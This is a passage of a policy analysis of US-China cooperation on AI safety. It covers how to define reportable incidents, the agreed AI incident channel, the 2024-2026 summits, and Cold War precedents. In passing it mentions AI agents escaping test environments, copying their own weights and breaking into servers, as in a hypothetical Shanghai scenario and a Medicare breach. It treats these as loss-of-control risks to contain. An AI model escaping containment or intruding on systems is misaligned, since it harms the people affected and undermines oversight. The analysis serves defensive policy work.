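The definition of "incident" affects which failures are recorded. If an incident requires serious damage, the Medicare breach does not count, and other governments miss a useful warning. If it includes any unauthorised access by an agent, the shared record may fill up with minor cases. A reasonable rule would include the Medicare breach in the record and reserve urgent calls for failures that are still spreading or that the other side might mistake for an attack.

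Testing methods are more sensitive. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that developers could use a test of a model's hacking skill to train models to hack. This is another reason for the two countries to agree on what to test for but keep the tests themselves private.

Companies may be reluctant to contribute to shared incident records because, as Zhang and Du explain in the University of Technology Sydney article, disclosure makes everyone safer but leaves the company that discloses worse off. If a report sets one developer back 3 units and benefits ten others by 1 unit each, the industry gains 7 units overall, but the developer still has a reason to keep quiet. Governments could require reports, or remove the company's name before sharing them. A flaw report can also look like a commercial attack. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability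 database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned internal use of the model.

RAND gives a reason for caution even with research on human control. Scientists study the inner workings of models to check that they are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have also inspired more efficient designs. These are especially useful to developers short of computing power, as many in China are. Work on containing and shutting down agents might have fewer side effects.

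Each country can take some of the most useful precautions on its own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent that cannot copy its own weights out of a data centre is much easier to switch off.

Of the possible forms of cooperation, pre-release testing varies most in how much each government would have to reveal. Each could test its own companies' models and tell the other that they passed, which would reveal almost nothing, but the other government couldn't check the result. Letting each side's experts examine the other's unreleased models would be far more convincing, but neither government is likely to allow it while it accuses the other of stealing or blocking technology.

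In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. Parallel work avoids most of the disclosures in the table, but each country must rely on the other's account of its own work.

RAND's contingency framework of May 2026 is about preparing for a time when closer cooperation becomes possible. According to Society Speaks' summary, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), the framework assumes that keeping options open for future engagement serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. This case for cooperation does not depend on goodwill towards China or on believing that the present government wants a deal.

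Preparing to cooperate after an AI accident is like buying insurance. Suppose preparation uses 1 unit of Washington's resources, and there is a 10 percent chance that a serious accident will suddenly make both governments want to cooperate. If having a plan ready would then be worth 20 units, preparation has an expected value of 2, which is more than the resources used. But a plan for joint testing requires Beijing to prepare too. If American officials plan alone, they may find after the accident that nobody in Beijing has the authority or equipment to do its half.

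### A pathogen or a missile?

Yang argues that the usual model for AI crisis talks, the hotline between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, suits only some AI risks. A handful of states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command. Most AI risk is different because capable models spread quickly among companies and countries. Yang would therefore treat AI risk more like a disease and build an early-warning system.

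Disease monitoring works because many clinics report small numbers of odd cases before anyone knows there is an epidemic. A similar system for AI would need reports from cloud providers, model hosts and network operators, including those outside both countries. The first sign of trouble might be an AI agent behaving strangely in Singapore, and the engineer who notices it would have no access to a direct line between Washington and Beijing.

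The comparison fits open-weight models best, because nobody can recall a copy once people have downloaded it. It fits an agent that runs only on its developer's servers less well, since the developer can turn it off. An early-warning network also would not have been enough at noon in the Shanghai scenario, because the incident was already known and the danger was retaliation, which only people with authority over the armed forces could prevent. That part of the problem looks like a missile crisis, so the two countries need a hotline as well as an early-warning network.

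A country that reported a dangerous flaw in its leading AI model might lose customers, just as a country that reports an outbreak early can face travel bans. An AI warning system would work better if governments agreed in advance not to punish prompt reports.

### Do the two sides take these dangers equally seriously?

Joint action arguably assumes that the two governments share a view of the danger. China Focus finds them further apart on AI policy than at any time in the past decade. If American officials see AI mainly as a source of advantage, or Chinese officials see safety talks as an attempt to contain China, the two governments might agree on shared mechanisms but not put them into practice.

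A fair amount of evidence suggests that people in both countries recognise the same dangers. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and experts. A Chinese standards committee told AI providers to be cautious about models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. American senators heard testimony about loss of control. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control". Because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that the concern exists but not how common it is. The Chinese standards also listed challenges to the socialist system among the security risks of AI content.

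The concern has lasted into 2026. Xiao reports that President Xi devoted one of the four parts of a July speech to AI safety, and urged countries to keep AI under human control. The Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes a visit by American experts to discuss loss of control with Chinese counterparts before the presidents met in May. Neither government has slowed its AI programme because of these speeches and visits.

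However, the two sides do not need to agree on the size of a risk if the precaution is cheap enough. Suppose a serious incident would do 10 units of damage to each country, and a warning line would halve the damage. If Washington puts the chance of an incident at 20 percent a year and Beijing puts it at 2 percent, then by their own estimates the line would save Washington an average of 1 unit a year and Beijing 0.1. If the line costs each of them 0.05 units a year, both should want it.

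Letting the other country's testers examine unreleased models might prevent just as much harm, but with a downside of 0.5 for each country. On these numbers, Washington would accept and Beijing would refuse. Disagreement about risk therefore seriously hinders the ambitious proposals, but hinders definitions, warnings and contact points much less.

A disagreement about trust may be more troublesome. According to Xiao, Western governments tend to think that rules and transparency can build trust gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. An American offer to start with procedures and see how they work could therefore seem premature to Beijing. Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, and let scientists meet online or in third countries without fear that it will limit their future travel.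 For emergencies, Xiao would start with named contacts in the relevant agencies, who could begin work before the two governments agree on anything broader.

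## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had set up an official dialogue on AI and promised to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US government says that in November 2026 they extended this principle to other major military decisions. The commitments appear in short statements that each government issued separately, not in a treaty, and the two governments' statements do not always match.

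### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and compared their approaches to AI risk. The Americans also objected to China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese to American restrictions on their AI industry. The talks produced no joint statement, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

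The two countries found it easier to agree at the United Nations. People's Daily notes that they co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI, though such resolutions are not binding.

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words, which makes it the best documented of their AI commitments. It covers only the decision to launch, not AI that detects incoming missiles, picks targets or advises the president. Under the Lima statement, a leader with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false warning would still count as being in control.

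### From Beijing to New York, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the "two leading AI powers" needed to promote the technology's development and improve its governance.

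Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the United States as a leader setting the terms, rather than as a partner in the relationship of equals that Guo described. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted that the two countries would be talking if China were leading the race. He said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world".

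The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that Washington had promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine of "strategic stability". Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based strategic stability on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect", a term Chinese diplomats have long wanted, to the start of that phrase. In November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity" instead.

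Responsibility for AI had meanwhile moved to the trade negotiators. Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, contrasts this with the Geneva round, which diplomats and science officials had shaped. It explains the move by noting that the trade teams already met often and so offered a fairly stable channel. As a result, Fudan expected the AI talks to lean towards trade-related matters, including export controls.

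In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, to take place before Xi's visit to Washington. Economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns when they met in New York on Sunday 20 September, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Kelly and colleagues point out that American officials then announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents had met.

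### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's official record of the visit, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), is a single page that lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also agreed that their armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The text doesn't link the memorandum to AI, but the memorandum could matter a great deal if an AI accident looked like an attack.

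The American record is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its AI passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two promises in almost the same words. Both governments have said publicly that they agreed to the channel, whatever they meant by it.

The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said the presidents had decided to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese text kept "AI". Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it respected Trump's term and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence"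 for AI that far outpaces humans, so an American official could conclude that the channel did not cover an escaped shopping agent. Trump's explanation suggests he meant the new term to cover everything the old one did, but a written definition would remove the doubt.

The presidents' remarks went further than the text. Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), a Russian state outlet, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries compete in AI but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. Under the three-tier framework, Xi wanted to keep the competitive and collaborative areas and abolish the adversarial one. Trump replied that AI concerned humanity's future and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. But around the same time, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American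 leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, still saw value in the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. Wang thought it suggested an effort to make the new stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

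### What Bessent added

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's text of the speech. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. The incident channel would let either country promptly alert the other to "serious incidents involving its models".

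The two governments have a published agreement only on the channel. Bessent expected to discuss testing and human judgment, but China's public summary of the September summit mentions neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Human judgment should be easier for Beijing to accept than testing, because Xi has used similar language. The term is also vague enough for each government to mean something different by it. It could require a person to approve each risky action an agent takes, or only require that someone can switch the agent off.

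### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but Xinhua reports no new agreement on AI.

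Bessent reported one the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he counted it among the main achievements of the trip. But he described it in three ways during a single interview:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions";
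- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would forbid warships from firing automatically at incoming missiles. Many carry guns that can do this, since a sailor would react too slowly, so neither navy is likely to have accepted that rule. The effect of the second would depend on whether one missile interception, or one drone strike, counts as a "major" action. Under the third, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. The third is the most believable version but the least useful, because it adds least to what armed forces already do.

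The evidence for this agreement is also weaker than for the Lima statement, which both governments published. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but it concerns AI in general, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

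It is unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for it. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, and neither government appears to have published an outcome. Washington may consider the presidents' meeting to have been the November exchange. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency behind the Korea Times article, had read the September fact sheet the same way, and Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But that meeting would have left no time to compare ways of testing a model. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the whole meeting lasted an hour, and the presidents also had trade, Taiwan, drugs and Iran to discuss.

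Trump and Xi expect to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to address tariff cuts there, along with a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The action plan for strategic stability could add detail to the AI commitments, but neither government has said the plan will cover AI.

### Trade moved faster

The AI dialogue and the Board of Trade, a new body for managing trade in non-sensitive goods, both date from the Beijing summit in May. By September the board had agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. It held its first formal meeting by video on 13 November, and a working group on farming was due to follow. By then, the two governments had settled only the AI dialogue's name and the month it would take place.

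George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that AI is harder, and that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because results would build trust. Trade is also easier to measure. Negotiators can count soybeans and compare customs rates, and ministries in both countries have done so for decades, but there is no accepted unit for AI incidents.

Because the AI talks share negotiators with the trade talks, AI has stayed on the agenda of every summit since May. For the same reason, Bessent, a finance minister, has done most of the work of explaining the AI channel to the public, though the people using it will need to understand software and, in the worst case, missiles.

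### What the channel still lacked

In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that the public statements did not specify which incidents call for an alert, who would staff the channel, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. LaRoche pointed to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example.

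The nuclear accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971, one of those Cold War arrangements, shows how much detail is missing. It settles most of the questions in a few short articles.

| | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What calls for a message** | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war | A "serious" incident, with no published definition |
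| **How it travels** | Mainly over the Washington–Moscow hotline, with operators always on duty | Unknown |
| **What the responsible side must do** | Try to make the weapon harmless | Unknown |
| **Whether the other side may ask questions** | Yes | Unknown |

The two governments may have settled some of this in private, but a secret definition would be of limited use because the companies that run the models would have to know the threshold to report anything.

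Bessent's phrase "its models" is also hard to apply in some cases. It works if an American company discovers its own agent on a server in Shanghai, because Washington would then know whose model was involved and could send the alert. If Chinese investigators found the intruder first, they would not know whose model it was and would have to ask. The phrase is even harder to apply to open-weight models. If a gang in Brazil runs a Chinese model on rented American computers, each government could reasonably expect the other to report it.

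Staffing is difficult partly because there may be too many crisis lines. If the armed forces conclude their memorandum, the two countries will have a military crisis line as well as the AI channel. Both lines would have to respond if an AI agent crashed a payment system during a naval stand-off. Unless the governments decide in advance which line takes priority, an engineer might tell Beijing that the crash was an accident while an admiral declines to comment.

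A duty to send alerts seems desirable, but it would make an attack look more likely whenever no alert arrived. The analysts in the Shanghai scenario put the probability of a state attack at 40 percent, and of malfunction and crime at 30 percent each. Suppose Washington would send a prompt alert in 80 percent of malfunctions, would send none after a crime, and would send a false one to cover up 10 percent of its attacks. If an alert arrives, the probability of an attack falls to (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 14 percent. If none arrives, it rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3), or 50 percent.

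Now suppose that American companies notice their agents' break-ins so slowly that Washington can send a prompt alert in only 25 percent of malfunctions. Silence should then barely change the analysts' estimate, leaving it at about 41 percent. But if Washington has promised prompt alerts and the analysts believe it, they will still calculate 50 percent. The numbers are invented, but the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took weeks to document, suggests the slower case is realistic. A government should therefore promise only the alerts that its companies' monitoring can support, and tell the other side roughly how good that monitoring is.

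Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even those. On 25 September, just after the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, called for the two governments to start by making a habit of talking. The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how routine this can be. Its operators have exchanged test messages around the clock for decades, including passages of literature, so that each side knows the line works and that someone is reading.

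### Which tiers the agreements fall into

| Commitment | Tier | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control of nuclear weapons** | Adversarial, with an agreed limit | Both governments announced it in 2024 |
| **Humans in major military decisions** | Adversarial, with an agreed limit | Washington announced it; no explanation of how it works |
| **Military crisis memorandum** | Adversarial, with a safeguard | Promised |
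| **AI incident channel** | Collaborative, to avoid a shared loss | Agreed; no published rules |
| **AI dialogue** | Collaborative | Agreed; November round unclear |
| **Exchange of testing practices** | Collaborative, to avoid a shared loss | An American expectation |

The two governments have published no agreed rules in the competitive tier, whether on distillation, false accounts, or how their companies may compete for customers in other countries. They have also published none on chip controls, which is less surprising because Washington tightened those controls in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

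On joint work for a shared gain, the two governments have agreed to almost as little. The eight September outcomes include nothing on medicine, joint research or science. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina, had already described progress in scientific and technological ties as uneven after the May summit. The only opening for such work is the word "benefits" in the description of the dialogue. A Chinese negotiator could use it to propose a shared tumour model, and an American one could answer that exchanging views on benefits is not the same as producing any.

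The two governments also differ on where the talks should lead. People's Daily wrote in June that China wanted a widely supported global framework for governing AI, with common standards. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The incident channel suits both positions for now, because Beijing can call it a first step without Washington having to agree to go further.

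The most developed cooperation between the two governments is outside AI. According to the Foreign Ministry's September text, Chinese and American police jointly solved several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects in both countries. In Shenzhen, Xi added that work against telephone and online fraud had also brought results. Fraudsters increasingly use AI, so these police contacts may deal with AI-related crime before the official AI dialogue does.

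## Can cooperation be kept separate from the rivalry?

On 16 November 2026 Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and discussed AI. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails", though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The chip dispute did not stop that conversation, but Beijing broke off other safety talks in 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan. If an incident channel closed whenever relations were bad, the two countries would lose it when they most needed it.

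### The case for separation

One argument for keeping the tiers separate is that talks about AI accidents are urgent. Beijing and Washington have disagreed about Taiwan since 1949, while an AI agent could escape from a test environment next week. If governments waited for a general settlement before discussing such accidents, the accidents would probably happen first.

Narrow technical talks also need little trust. If American engineers explain how they check whether an agent can break out of its test environment, their Chinese counterparts can try the method on their own models without having to believe anything about American intentions. If it doesn't work, they have lost little time. Regular meetings would also get both sides into the habit of talking, which helps in a crisis.

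MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, propose a way to keep the official AI dialogue separate from the rivalry. They would exclude chip export controls, Chinese access to American models, and American pressure on China to give up open-weight models. The two sides would tell each other how they assess and reduce a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's, so there would be no bargain that a dispute over another issue could upset.

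The plan could win support from people who disagree about chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, argues, as MacCarthy and Schonander of Brookings do, that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". But he also hopes the talks will lead to some constraints on China's AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander rightly reject that aim, because Beijing would see it as another form of export control.

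A narrow agenda is not enough to keep talks on topic. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They want each delegation to include both senior officials and engineers.

Avoiding bargains does not guarantee speed either. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy he already favoured, so only the timing and setting needed negotiation. But Sullivan recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so agreeing to it meant visibly disagreeing with Moscow.

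### Smallpox, warships and nuclear weapons

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travellers could still bring it back. *Smallpox Eradication* recounts that the Soviet delegation to the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed a worldwide eradication programme in 1959, but that the effort had few staff and little money for eight years.

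The United States was initially opposed. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, D. A. Henderson recalls that it became involved indirectly, after a measles vaccine trial in what is now Burkina Faso. In 1967 the WHO began a much stronger campaign and chose Henderson, an American, to lead it. The campaign continued through the Vietnam War, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, less than five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan.

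American and Soviet scientists had already cooperated on polio during the Cold War. Between 1956 and 1959 the American virologist Albert Sabin worked with Soviet colleagues on an oral vaccine, which they tested on 10 million Soviet children, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*.

These cases are good evidence that hostile states can work together for years, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Eradicating smallpox gave neither superpower an advantage over the other. The WHO ran the campaign, so neither could stop it by cancelling a bilateral meeting. The cooperation did not soften the rivalry, either. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the Soviet military had developed smallpox as a weapon while Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate it.

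The Incidents at Sea agreement is closer to the AI incident channel, because it dealt with accidents between armed forces. American and Soviet warships used to follow and harass each other at close range. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies began them in 1971. They signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, less than three weeks after the United States began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The agreement required ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when spying. The navies met about once a year to review incidents.

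The agreement could not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the United States claimed a right of passage that the Soviet Union denied. Neither government abandoned the agreement, and in 1989 they settled the legal dispute in a joint statement. A similar arrangement for AI might survive a serious violation, but it would not stop a government from using an AI agent for a deliberate attack.

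Nuclear safety offers a useful precedent for sharing ways to contain AI agents. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the coded locks that prevented unauthorised use of some US nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. They didn't need a treaty to do this, because Americans would also be safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a nuclear weapon.

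*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) recommends a more ambitious model, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to check a treaty limiting the size of tests. But relations were improving quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the experiment is little evidence of whether joint work can begin when relations are getting worse.

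Broad promises were less effective. In 1973 the two superpowers agreed in general terms to restrain hostility and reduce the danger of nuclear war, but the agreement achieved little, and Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated it for the United States, considered it only marginally useful. Breaches were harder to identify than a ship coming too close to another, because nobody could say exactly when a government had failed to restrain its hostility.

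### When Beijing stopped talking

China has been less willing than the Soviet Union was to keep safety talks apart from other disputes. In September 2021 the American climate envoy, John Kerry, visited Tianjin and spoke to Foreign Minister Wang Yi by video. The United States wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship. Wang replied that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

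Wang's remark was partly a prediction. Joint work needs visas, budgets and officials willing to risk their careers on it, and these become scarcer as relations worsen. The remark was also a demand, because Wang told Washington to stop treating China as a rival and to respond to lists of complaints Beijing had already presented. Kerry replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out of global*). Two months later the two countries issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow, so their cooperation on climate continued for a while.

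In May 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in a speech on China that no country should hold back progress on shared problems because of bilateral differences. China did so on eight matters that August, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), a Chinese government statement, cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks, along with cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal immigrants.

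The Diplomat's *China suspends military dialogues, climate change talks with US* (2022) observed that the suspended talks were top priorities of the Biden administration. Beijing probably chose them for that reason, since cancelling meetings that Washington didn't want wouldn't have punished it. This creates a dilemma for advocates of AI safety talks, because the more publicly Washington insists that an AI channel is vital, the more Beijing can hurt Washington by closing it.

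The cancelled military talks included the meetings on safety at sea that Godek and Elmgren use as their model for an AI incident forum. Beijing cancelled these meetings even though Chinese and American sailors were about equally likely to die in a collision. This counts against the argument in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, that "mutual vulnerability makes a notification channel self-enforcing". The essay argues more convincingly that AI might be easier to coordinate than trade because only about two dozen organisations develop frontier models, compared with tens of thousands of exporters.

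The talks most relevant to an emergency took the longest to restart. Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, but high-level military talks did not resume until a year later. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Beijing stopped talks again in July 2024, declining a second round on nuclear arms control and citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held the first round the previous November. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists several packages that Washington had approved since then, including $360 million of drones and loitering munitions. The State Department replied that China's decision "undermines strategic stability".

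Taiwan may not have been the only reason Beijing suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) points out that the Chinese spokesperson also complained about the general political atmosphere. American officials wanted more openness about China's weapons and complained that they learned nothing new. Chinese officials wanted Washington to give up "strategic competition" and saw no sign that it would. If Kulacki is right, Beijing suspended talks it already thought had little value, and an AI dialogue that offered China nothing would be just as easy to drop.

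However, Beijing can evidently separate one military subject from another when it wants to. Sullivan's timetable implies that American and Chinese diplomats were still negotiating the statement on AI and nuclear weapons after Beijing had halted the arms-control talks. The presidents announced the statement that November. Within days, China's defence minister declined to meet the American defence secretary (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

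Rules that ships can follow without talks between their governments may also be harder to suspend. In 2014 China, the United States and 19 other countries adopted a code for unplanned encounters at sea, which tells captains how to signal and keep clear of one another. The code was not on Beijing's 2022 list. An AI equivalent would be a standard format for incident warnings that engineers on both sides already knew how to use, whether or not their ministers were meeting.

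Most of what Beijing suspended has since restarted. In Shenzhen, Xi praised the two countries' work on drugs and the return of illegal immigrants, according to Xinhua. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also discussed nuclear arms there in their first three-way meeting, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026).

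But the AI dialogue has not yet faced the kind of dispute that stopped the earlier talks. In September, ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had delayed announcing a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Washington to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations. The AI talks may have survived the new chip controls partly because Washington had held back on Taiwan, which Beijing cares about more.

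### Which precedents fit AI?

Sullivan thinks the comparison with nuclear arms control has some merit, but gives five reasons why AI needs a different approach. These reasons apply to some precedents more than others.

| How AI differs, according to Sullivan | Effect on the precedents |
|---|---|
| **Inspectors can count missiles, but not algorithms** | Limits on models cannot simply copy arms treaties; incident warnings need no counting |
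| **The same model can do research and cause lethal harm** | A vaccine is easier to share than a model |
| **Threats also come from terrorists and from AI itself** | The two countries have a common enemy, as with smallpox |
| **Competing private companies build American AI** | Navies commanded the ships they made rules for; governments would have to get companies to report |
| **Experts disagree about how far and fast AI will go** | Fixed limits may soon be out of date, so regular reviews matter more |

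The Incidents at Sea agreement carries over to AI better than the other old arrangements. It set rules for conduct without limiting anyone's weapons, and its annual reviews let the navies adjust to new problems. An AI version would also have to require developers to report to their governments, which the navies didn't need because their captains already took orders. Engineers may also see only a crashed server and not know who or what caused it, while a captain could see the other ship.

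Cooperation on smallpox is a good precedent for some narrower tasks, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, and it suggests using an international body that neither government can shut down. It is a poor precedent for exchanging frontier models. Limiting the development of such models is even harder, because it depends on the kind of verification that Sullivan considers most difficult.

### When every tier uses the same technology

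Some critics think AI cannot be divided into separate areas at all. In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), Bill Drexel examines AI in war, state power, human genetics and catastrophic risks. He argues that these share one underlying technology, so a policy aimed at one affects the others, and cites the American chip controls as an example. Refusing to sell chips to China because its army might use them also affects a Chinese laboratory that wants to test whether AI agents can escape.

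Officials can separate talks without separating the technology, though Drexel is right about the effects. They can decide what a meeting covers, who attends and which documents leave the room. Brundage and Werner concede that safety and competition are "deeply intertwined" in AI, but say the same was true of nuclear technology. The superpowers competed to sell reactors and build bombs while signing arms agreements and setting up hotlines.

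Still, what separate talks can achieve is limited because cooperation and rivalry involve the same technology. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of official AI talks to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to it. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Mythos and the related Fable model, and a month later the more capable Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan would keep access off the agenda, so Chinese officials would be discussing the dangers of a model their own experts could not examine.

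A related worry is that what China learns about safety will make its AI more capable. In their risk ratings, Bucknall and colleagues confirm that this can happen, especially with evaluations. Even a method that only makes models more reliable would be useful to an army, but it would also protect Americans, as the locks on Soviet nuclear weapons did. Suppose a way of containing agents cuts the yearly chance of a Chinese agent seriously harming the United States from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the harm would be 50 units. Sharing the method would then prevent an average of 3 units of harm a year. Washington should share it if the help it gives Chinese developers would do the United States less harm than that.

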